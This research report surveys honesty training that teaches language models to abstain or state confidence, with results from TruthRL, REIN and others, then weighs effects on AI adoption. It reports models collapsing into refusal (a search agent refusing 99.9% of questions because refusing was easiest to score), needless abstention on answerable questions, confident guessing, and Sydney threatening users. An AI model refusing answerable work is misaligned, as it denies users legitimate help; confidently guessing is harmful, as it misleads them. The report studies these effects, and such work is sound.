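Targeted honesty training can cut a small model's wrong answers by half or more without making the model larger, but it usually reduces the number of right answers too. The size of that loss depends on how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and on how much credit it gets for abstaining.

### A separate score for "I don't know"

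The simplest method gives a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average reward equals the model's net score. In the earlier example of reasoning training, one of the eight sampled answers was right, five were wrong and two were abstentions. Under this method, their average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, and the standard deviation is about 0.71.

| Answers | Advantage under a right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward | Advantage under the three-way reward |
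|---|---|---|---|
| 1 right | +2.65 | +1 | +2.12 |
| 5 wrong | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| 2 abstentions | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Training now reinforces the abstentions. The six attempts to answer have an average advantage of −0.24, so the model learns to attempt this question less often.

An abstention scores above the average reward whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If the model had been right four times, wrong twice and abstained twice, the average would be +0.25 and training would discourage abstaining. Whether training encourages abstaining therefore depends on how the model does on each question, and nobody has to label in advance what it knows. Training also favors abstaining on questions the model never gets right. The model would learn nothing from those questions if the reward only distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

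*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same algorithm to train models with each reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Abstention and hallucination rate are calculated from the other two columns.

| Setting | Reward | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstention | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieved documents | Before training | 49% | 44% | 8% | 85% |
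| | Right-or-wrong | 60% | 40% | 0% | 99% |
| | Three-way | 57% | 19% | 24% | 45% |
| From memory | Before training | 40% | 45% | 15% | 74% |
| | Right-or-wrong | 43% | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| | Three-way | 39% | 16% | 45% | 27% |

When the model could consult documents, the three-way reward, which gives credit for abstaining, made it more accurate than it was before training and cut its wrong answers by more than half. A fairer comparison is with right-or-wrong training, since a developer could have used that instead. Compared with that, the three-way reward produced about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but also 20 fewer wrong ones when the model had documents and 41 fewer when it answered from memory.

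The behavior carried over to three question sets not used in training. Averaged over all four sets, with documents, the model trained with the three-way reward gave wrong answers 19% of the time and correct answers 44% of the time, compared with 48% and 52% under the right-or-wrong reward.

### The rising price of caution

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining but kept +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy here is calculated from their other figures.

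| Score for abstaining | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 51% | 16% | 34% |

Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 prevented about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising it again to +0.5 lost about six right answers while preventing fewer than four wrong ones. At first, training removes answers for which the model has little support, so few right answers are lost. After that, it has to suppress answers that are often correct.

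Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a larger loss of correct answers. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. With "I don't know" added as an option, the model got 65% right and 27% wrong before this training. After training with a score of +0.3 for abstaining, it got 48% right and 10% wrong, so it lost about one right answer for each error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences would mean little, but both of these changes were 17 percentage points.

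IBM's smaller Granite model, with 2 billion parameters, abstained on 78% of the questions when abstaining scored 0 and on all of them when it scored +0.3. The reward encourages a weak model to abstain. Before training, Granite was wrong slightly more often than right, so answering every question would have averaged slightly below zero, while always abstaining scored 0.3 per question. Such a model can score higher only by picking out the questions it is likely to get right.

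On open-ended math, Granite had the opposite problem. It almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", and repeated the reinforcement learning. Because the replacements were random, the model couldn't learn from them when to abstain. After this training, Granite abstained on 39% of problems, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% after reinforcement learning alone, and its wrong answers fell by only 8 points.

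A stricter condition for rewarding abstention can keep the drawbacks of honesty training small. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model reason, write a short reflection on whether its draft answer was reliable, and then answer or abstain. During training, the model attempted each question 16 times, and abstaining was rewarded if every attempt failed but penalized if any succeeded. A separate reward depended on whether the reflection judged the draft correctly.

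The models were trained by reinforcement learning on grade-school math only, then tested on that and three other sets of math and commonsense questions. The table shows averages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the last two columns calculated from the published accuracy and coverage (the share of questions the model answers).

| Version | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
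| Base model | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Trained to reflect, with no reward for abstaining | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Trained to reflect and abstain | 72% | 19% | 10% |

Rewarding abstention removed about 9 wrong answers per 100 questions and less than one right answer. Huang and colleagues emphasize a 58–72% reduction in their "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong drafts that a model endorses when it reflects on them. The models still answered 86–91% of questions. Wrong final answers fell by less, about 46% for this model.

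The condition favors answering, since one success in 16 attempts counts as knowing. Many errors therefore remain, including on about a third of the problems in the hardest math set. Some abstentions were also needless. When the researchers gave the model 64 attempts at each question, it could correctly answer roughly a fifth of those it had abstained on.

Liang and colleagues made the model explain its abstentions. One of their examples asks for x² + y but never defines y. On an unanswerable question like this, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, and correctly identifying the missing information earned another 0.7. On an answerable question, "I don't know" lost a point.

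With this reward and some preliminary fine-tuning, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and correctly identified the problem in 55%. Abstention on answerable questions rose only from 19% to 20%, and accuracy on them rose from 49% to 57%. However, the same model reached 68% accuracy when trained without any unanswerable questions, so abstention still lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

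The penalty for needless abstention had a large effect. Without it, the model abstained on 82% of the unanswerable questions but also on 36% of the answerable ones.

### When refusing is the easiest way to score

Refusing is much easier than solving a problem, so a model can learn to refuse before it learns anything better. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found this in search agents, which look things up over several steps before answering. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. Under this scoring, the agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, but after training it refused 99.9% of questions. The same training without the 0.05 points produced an agent that got 49% right.

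A likely explanation is that the agent's early searches seldom succeeded, so the small but certain reward for refusing was the easiest to find. Once every sampled response is a refusal, the agent cannot learn that answering would earn a higher reward.

The collapse did not happen when the researchers fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 examples of successful searching before training it with rewards. A higher fixed reward for refusing then reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right ones. With no reward for refusing, the agent got 55% right and 44% wrong. A reward of 0.2 gave 49% right and 27% wrong, and a reward of 0.8 gave 43% right and 13% wrong.

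Zhang and colleagues improved on this by setting a different refusal reward for each question:

**base refusal reward = 1 − *p*^γ**

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a question that an earlier version of the agent got right, and γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.2, the reward for refusing is about 0.37 on a question the agent gets right 10% of the time, and about 0.13 on one it gets right half the time. The training also reduces the reward whenever the agent refuses more often than would be expected from these success rates. The resulting agent got 53% of questions right and 28% wrong, which is about as many errors as with the fixed reward of 0.2 and four more right answers per 100 questions.

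Adding unanswerable questions to the training data had less predictable effects. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the agent without preliminary fine-tuning refused 52% of test questions, while the agent with it refused only 2%. Song, Shi and Zhao reported in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that the method succeeded on math, but these results suggest that its success may not extend to search.

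A crude grader can also teach a model to abstain almost every time. TruthRL reports that when a simple rule-based check replaced the language model that judged answers, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. The rule-based check presumably rejected many good answers, so the model learned that answering was likely to be penalized.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found no consistent benefit from reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They used only 504 training questions, so this is weak evidence against the method. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On TriviaQA, a simpler filter based on the original model's judgment of its own answers released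 20% of the answers, and 23% of those were wrong. The selector released 31%, and 14.5% of those were wrong.

The improvement did not transfer well to a second set of trivia questions, drawn from real Google searches. The selector did better than the filter on these but still scored below a system that never answers. A system can therefore learn when to trust answers to one kind of question and still misjudge answers to another, even when both kinds look like ordinary trivia.

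### Rewarding accurate confidence

A different approach lets the model answer every question but trains it to state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

**reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²**

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as the chance of rain.

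Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 70%, its expected reward is 0.7 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.49. If it claims to be certain, its expected reward is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, when the chance of being right is *p*, stating a confidence of *p* maximizes the expected reward, which is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

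The second property does not hold for every scoring rule. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average for honestly stating 30% confidence. It could earn zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the deliberately wrong answer also earns zero, but an honest attempt never earns less than zero on average.

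The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, some with one or both of the needed paragraphs removed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

| Version | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
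| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Reward with the Brier score | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

Training the model to state its confidence honestly lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and did not lower it on the other tests. The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, but training that graded answers only as right or wrong had made this error larger than in the base model.

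This training does not directly reduce the share of wrong answers, because the model still answers every question. Someone has to decide how to handle an answer with 40% confidence. A user might check it, or a developer might have the system abstain below some confidence threshold.

### Voicing doubt instead of withholding answers

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that such a threshold would discard too many correct answers. Their paper, from Google Research and Tel Aviv University, distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to withhold.

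A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For factual questions, Yona and colleagues find that published values mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.69 despite near-perfect calibration on HotpotQA.

Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has a discrimination of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to discard 52% of its right answers. With a discrimination of 0.85, it would still discard about 28% of them, and it would discard less than 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

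"Faithful uncertainty" is a proposed alternative to having the model abstain when it is unsure. The model gives its best answer but words it to match its internal confidence, meaning how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. If 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right, abstaining on those questions would lose the right answers along with the wrong ones. Saying "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure" keeps the right answers and warns the user that any of them could be wrong.

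The proposal reduces hallucination partly by definition, since Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. That is reasonable when a model presents a guess as a guess. But a hedged wrong answer can still count as incorrect on a benchmark such as SimpleQA, so following the proposal might not improve a developer's published score. Hedging also helps only if users notice it and act on it. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer decisive answers, and suggest expressing doubt about a particular date or line of code instead of hedging the whole response.

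Training this behavior is difficult because the right amount of doubt changes as the model learns. If a training example has the model answer "I'm not sure" about a fact, that answer becomes false once the model has learned the fact. A model could also learn to hedge whenever a name looks rare, which would sound honest without reflecting its confidence. Wording that matches the model's confidence also doesn't help with errors the model would repeat every time.

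Yona and colleagues also claim that most progress on factual questions has come from expanding models' knowledge, not from improving their ability to recognize its limits. That fits the earlier evidence on scale, but not the recent gains at OpenAI and Google, which came mostly from models abstaining more often. Some of the added abstention could come from a general reluctance to answer rather than a better ability to separate questions the models would get right from those they would get wrong. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro with almost no loss of accuracy.

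### Do models already hold a signal of ignorance?

If a model's internal activity already indicates that it lacks an answer, training only has to connect that signal to what the model writes. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. The test questions included some with no known answer and some whose supplied text lacked a needed fact.

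A model scores every possible next token before it writes anything. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference means the model favours answering. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained 98% of the time.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average discrimination of 0.81, so the models carried information about whether a question had an answer. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

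To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues identified the parts of each model that most affected the decision to answer or abstain, typically about 5% of its components. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the late components reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstention from 32% to 42%. Increasing caution across the board therefore has the same drawback whether it is done inside the model or through the reward.

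Training a small network on the components' activity worked better than strengthening the components. The network was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own leaning toward answering or abstaining. Abstention on answerable questions fell from 32% to 13%. Since the test had about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, these figures imply that the rate of answering unanswerable questions fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering answerable questions that the models would have declined.

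This particular circuit may not be essential, because an existing detector that reads the models' activity more broadly was right 79% of the time. The gain also shrank to about 7 points on two unfamiliar datasets.

Liang and colleagues' work supports the idea that models have an unused ability to abstain. Before training their 3-billion-parameter model, they put five worked examples in its prompt, one of them an abstention. This alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%, close to the 68% reached after training. Training also made the model more accurate on answerable questions.

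Nguyen and colleagues tested only whether models can recognize that a question lacks an answer, which is easier than recognizing that a remembered fact is wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that a model's own signals of doubt can help it abstain on factual questions, and tend to help more in larger Llama models. The main limitation is that confident errors produce no such signals. Yona and colleagues point to a 2025 experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, in which models learned to confess to deliberate violations but not to hallucinations. Much of the task in handling missing information is therefore getting models to act on a signal they already have, but that signal is often absent when they misremember a fact.

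### What developers say about their own training

OpenAI has described one form of honesty training in a released model, GPT-5, which it rewarded for admitting that a task was impossible. In announcing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI didn't identify what made that model guess less.

Google researchers have published a paper arguing for faithful uncertainty, but it is a proposal and doesn't describe how Google trained Gemini. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a short section on model training and devotes most of its first 90 pages to dangerous misuse and loss of control. Its alignment assessment covers behavior such as cheating and overreach, which differs from guessing at facts. Argon's low hallucination rate is therefore consistent with honesty training but not evidence of a particular method.

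Published research also may not reflect how companies train their products. Meta employees worked on TruthRL and Alibaba employees worked on the search-agent study, but neither paper describes the training of a commercial chatbot. A company's stated commitment to honesty would not guarantee an honest model either. Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more often than Fable 5, so any honesty training Anthropic gave it was either too weak to prevent the increase or aimed at something other than guessing.

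### Honesty training compared with scale and reasoning

TruthRL applied the same training to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, which allows a direct comparison between the effects of training and scale. The table shows the models' results on CRAG with retrieved documents, before and after training. Accuracy and hallucination rate are calculated from the published scores.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share | Hallucination rate |
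|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45% → 38% | 45% → 16% | 83% → 26% |
| 7 billion | 49% → 50% | 38% → 17% | 75% → 35% |
| 32 billion | 56% → 58% | 27% → 18% | 62% → 44% |

Without honesty training, a roughly tenfold increase in model size cut the share of wrong answers by 18 points and raised accuracy by 11 points. Honesty training cut the smallest model's share of wrong answers by 29 points, to well below that of the 32-billion-parameter model without such training, but it also lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 7 points. After honesty training, all three models gave wrong answers about equally often, but the larger ones got more questions right, so scale and honesty training complement each other.

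The same pattern appears on unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues' trained 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 68% of them, compared with 57% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without that training and 52% for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Both larger models were far more accurate on answerable questions.

Right-or-wrong reinforcement learning, the standard form of reasoning training, raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by 12 points when the model had documents to consult, but reduced wrong answers by only 4 points. When the model answered from memory, accuracy rose by 3 points and wrong answers rose by 13.

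Honesty training may help less in models that already abstain fairly often. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, TruthRL reduced the average share of wrong answers across the four question sets from 29% to 21% and left accuracy at 51%. The share of wrong answers fell by about a quarter, compared with almost two thirds for the 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 got 28% of the same questions wrong but 65% right, so its net score was still higher than that of the trained 70-billion-parameter model.

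## Do lower hallucination rates speed adoption, and would developers seek them anyway?

Fewer errors probably lead to more use of AI, but the effect depends heavily on the task, and the main surveys of AI use do not measure it. Developers have commercial reasons to remove the errors customers notice, but weaker reasons to remove the rest.

Honesty research could speed up AI development in general, which some safety researchers would consider a drawback. The proposed argument is that if models make fewer errors, people and companies will pay to use them more, and developers will spend part of the added revenue on computing power to build more capable models. Each step in this argument needs its own evidence.

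### When does a lower error rate change what people do?

Suppose a model does a task that would otherwise take $20 worth of someone's time. Checking the output and fixing any error costs $8, and an error that nobody notices costs $200. If *e* is the error rate, the average values per task are

**value without checking = $20 − $200 × *e***

**value with checking = $20 − $8 = $12**

| Error rate | Value without checking | Value with checking | Better choice |
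|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$20 | $12 | Check |
| 10% | $0 | $12 | Check |
| 4% | $12 | $12 | Either |
| 2% | $16 | $12 | Don't check |

Skipping the check saves money only when the error rate is below 4%, which is the cost of checking divided by the cost of an unnoticed error. A user should check the model's work at a 20% error rate and also at 10%, so halving the errors doesn't change what the user does or what the model is worth. Cutting the rate from 4% to 2% removes far fewer errors but makes the model worth $4 more per task.

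The threshold varies by task. If an unnoticed error costs only $20, skipping the check pays at any error rate below 40%. If checking costs $25, which is more than the task saves, the user must either trust the model unchecked or do without it, and trusting it pays when the error rate is below 10%. A drop from 12% to 6% would then turn a loss of $4 per task into a gain of $8, giving people who had avoided the model a reason to use it. Legal research may sometimes be like this, because verifying a memo can take as long as writing it. Across millions of tasks with different thresholds, total use could rise fairly smoothly as error rates fall, even if most users have no reason to change their habits at any given step.

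A model saves nothing when it abstains, because someone still has to do the task. Suppose a developer retrains the model with the 20% error rate so that it abstains on 30% of tasks and gets 2% wrong. The user can stop checking, and the model is worth 0.7 × $20 − 0.02 × $200 = $10 per task. That is $2 less than the old model was worth with checking, even though the new one makes a tenth as many errors. Even a model that never made an error would be worth less than $12 per task if it abstained on more than 40% of tasks.

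This result depends on $8 covering both finding and fixing an error. If the user has to redo the task by hand after finding an error, the old model is worth only $8 with checking, and the cautious one is better. Halving the old model's error rate would then be worth about $2 per task. Abstention is therefore most valuable where wrong answers are hard to fix.

Users also don't know a model's true error rate. Someone who checks 20 outputs has a 44% chance of finding no errors if the model is wrong 4% of the time, and a 12% chance if it is wrong 10% of the time. Many people will therefore trust a model too early, while others will keep checking longer than they need to. As a result, an improvement may take a while to change how people use a model, and use may grow because of a reputation for reliability even if the model hasn't improved.

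### What companies say about inaccuracy

Companies report trouble with wrong outputs. The consulting firm McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 about their organizations' use of AI. According to CX Today's *McKinsey's State Of AI*, 51% reported at least one negative consequence, and inaccuracy was the most common, at 30%. The next survey, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) describe in *The state of AI in 2026*, still lists inaccuracy among the risks organizations are working to reduce.

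Companies expanded their use of AI despite these problems. In 2025, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, and 89% said so in 2026. Among those organizations, the share scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. McKinsey published no matching figure for inaccuracy, so the survey can't show whether costs or inaccuracy limited use more.

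Some companies may cope with errors by checking AI output. McKinsey calls 6% of its survey respondents "high performers" because they attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. They were more likely than others to have determined when a person needs to validate a model's output. This fits the worked example, in which checked use is profitable at error rates far too high for unchecked use. But there were only 92 high performers, and they also spent more on AI and redesigned more of their work, so the survey doesn't isolate the benefit of checking.

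AlphaSense's *The 2026 State of AI for Business and Finance* (2026) reports a survey in which buyers wanted accuracy most, ahead of privacy, output quality and speed. It also reports that reliability still takes substantial human effort. The respondents were decision-makers already engaged with AI, and AlphaSense has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI research tools to businesses and financial firms. Respondents can also rank accuracy first without acting on it, whereas paying more for accuracy or switching suppliers to get it would be evidence of an effect on sales.

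Businesses that stay away from AI mostly give reasons other than errors. The North Carolina Department of Commerce published Census Bureau data on businesses in the state that did not plan to use AI in the next six months. Businesses could choose more than one reason. About 63% said that AI was not applicable to their operations, 22% cited lack of knowledge, and 22% cited concerns about privacy or security. Only 13% said the technology was not mature enough, which is the published reason closest to a complaint about errors. Some that chose "not applicable" may have meant that they could not trust AI with their work, but it seems unlikely that most did.

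### Use grew while models still guessed

The polling company Gallup asks American employees how often they use AI at work. The figures in the table come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

| Quarter | At least a few times a year | Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | 40% | 8% |
| Third, 2025 | 45% | 10% |
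| Fourth, 2025 | 46% | – |
| First, 2026 | 50% | 13% |
| Third, 2026 | 53% | 16% |

Kemp reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that the share of employees who said their organization had integrated AI tools also rose, from 41% to 47%, in the second quarter of 2026.

Between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The office-rental company WeWork analyzed the bureau's data and found that the share rose from 17.7% in January to 21.7% in July, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. These figures are much lower than McKinsey's because the bureau surveys businesses of every size, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue.

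In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question from whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in "any of its business functions", so earlier figures are not comparable with later ones. On the old question, the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption had grown by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in a year. This implies a rise from about 6% to 10%, so the new wording probably accounts for much of the apparent jump to 18% at the end of 2025.

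All this growth happened while the leading models still guessed often. Through the spring and summer of 2026, when OpenAI's best models did not get an AA-Omniscience question right, they gave a wrong answer well over four fifths of the time rather than declining to answer. Rapid adoption therefore does not require a low hallucination rate. ChatGPT was an earlier and more dramatic example. It often invented facts after its launch in late 2022, yet UBS analysts estimated that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

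Errors may still affect use. Use might have grown faster with more reliable models, and models were becoming more accurate over the same period, so their share of wrong answers fell even where their hallucination rate did not. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose share of wrong claims in ordinary conversations was about a third of o3's. In Gallup's data, use rose by five points in the quarter that ended around then and by only one point in the next quarter. If fewer errors had an immediate and powerful effect on use, the larger rise should have come after the release. This is weak evidence, though, because many employees use other companies' models, and employers can take months to change their tools.

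Counting users may also miss the effect. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey described by Nordqvist (2026) in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% six months earlier. But generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. It saved an estimated 2.2% of work hours, or about 20 minutes for each hour of use. If existing users stop checking a model's output, or give it tasks that were too risky before, models may do much more work without any increase in the number of users.

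*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes that work in more detail, based on about 117,000 responses to a Census supplement with a response rate of only about 10%. In businesses whose workers used generative AI, the most common tasks were writing or editing (85%), searching for information or technical help (50%) and analyzing documents (47%). A false fact in a search answer is often harder to spot than a mistake in a draft of one's own email, so a lower hallucination rate would be more likely to increase use for search and document analysis.

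In the same data, high stakes do not appear to keep AI out of an industry. Bonney and colleagues found that 50–60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI, compared with 18% of all firms. Errors in a legal or financial document can be expensive, but these firms employ people who can check the work. Two thirds of the businesses using AI said it only supplemented workers' tasks, without replacing any or adding new ones.

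None of these surveys measures the effect, because that would require comparing otherwise similar users whose models make errors at different rates. Developers are well placed to make this comparison. A company could randomly give some customers a model that abstains more often, then compare how many customers in each group keep paying and how much work they give the model. Comparing model generations is less useful because price, speed and general ability also change.

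### From paid use to computing power

The later steps of the chain are not guaranteed either. Greater use raises revenue directly when customers pay by the amount of text a model reads and writes, but not when they pay a fixed monthly subscription. Michael Chui, who co-wrote McKinsey's 2026 report, observes that companies increasingly treat spending on chatbots as a necessary cost of business, like office software. Such companies may keep renewing whether or not the error rate falls.

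Companies also plan to spend more on AI without having seen much financial return. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of respondents expected their organization's AI investment to rise over the next year, while the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 80% of respondents who used AI at work thought it had made them more productive, which may partly explain the planned spending. Spending does not closely follow measured benefits, so a measured improvement in reliability need not produce a matching increase in revenue for AI developers.

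Developers pay for computing power with money from investors as well as current revenue, and those investors are betting on future sales. This could weaken the effect of reliability on computing power, since investors may fund new data centers regardless, or strengthen it if a visible drop in errors leads them to expect much larger markets. A large reduction in errors in medicine or law would be more persuasive than a small one in casual conversation.

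### Why developers might do the work anyway

If customers prefer more reliable models, developers have a commercial reason to reduce hallucination. OpenAI, for example, has published research on why models guess and has given GPT-5 some honesty training. When outside researchers do honesty work that developers would have done anyway, they mainly make it happen sooner.

Rankings now give developers another reason to reduce hallucinations. Hallucination rate makes up 5% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra accounts for about two of the six points between them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Astra on the index despite being less accurate, and Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and stronger performance as an agent. The top models are often within a point of each other, so even a 5% weight can change their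 order.

Other pressures discourage developers from making models more cautious. Most of the leaderboards that Kalai and colleagues surveyed reward guessing. The consistency check they tested lowers accuracy and requires three responses from the model instead of one. The extra responses add to operating costs, which already lead a fifth of companies to limit their use of AI.

Price can outweigh reliability in a buyer's decision. Even at a 50% launch discount, Argon cost $1.99 per task on the Intelligence Index, 2.7 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol scored almost as high, though it guessed far more often. A company that checks every output anyway would have little reason to pay the difference.

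Users may also dislike abstentions, since they notice at once when a model doesn't answer but can be satisfied with a plausible wrong answer until someone discovers the error. A developer who trains a model on users' ratings could therefore end up rewarding confident guesses. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is. This leaves developers a lot of room to decide how often a model should guess.

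The harm from an unnoticed error also falls mostly on the user, or on someone the user advises. In the worked example, the user loses $200 and may never trace the loss to the model. The developer loses a sale only if the customer finds out. Competition should therefore do more to reduce obvious mistakes, such as an invented court case that a judge notices, than subtle ones, such as a real case cited for something it does not support.

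Limited disclosure makes this worse. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for reliability they cannot verify, so developers gain less from improving it. Independent benchmarks help, but an individual developer has less reason to provide this kind of honesty research, because the results also show when its competitors are better.

Secrecy about training also makes it hard to tell whether outside research is redundant. If Google reduced Argon's hallucination rate with a method much like the published ones, outside researchers may have helped the company, or may only have rediscovered what it already knew. Even a rediscovery can be useful to a company that lags behind, because other developers can copy a method once it is published.

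### The dispute over human feedback and ChatGPT

Safety researchers have already had a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping it would lead to better ways of supervising advanced AI. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which became an enormous commercial success.

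Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended that research less than two months after ChatGPT's release. Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Because safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, Christiano expected their accidental contribution to progress to be small. Christiano later added a "wild" guess that the work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

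Oliver Habryka, one of the post's main critics, replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of that impact to RLHF. Apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime, which cast doubt on the claim that somebody else would soon have done it.

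Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. It was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, and it went viral because most people had not realized how good language models had become. Two similar OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano considered text-davinci-003 a real but modest improvement.

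The commenters then discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which insulted and threatened some users in early 2023. Habryka believed, based on another commenter's guess, that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he took its behavior as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF were not good enough for a commercial product. Someone replied that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggested that Microsoft had trained it badly. Another commenter proposed that RLHF might do little to improve a model's good responses but a lot to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones.

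That suggestion is relevant to hallucination because a company may care less about the average error rate than about the chance of one very damaging answer. If so, a method that prevents rare but serious errors could have a larger commercial effect than one would expect from its benchmark results.

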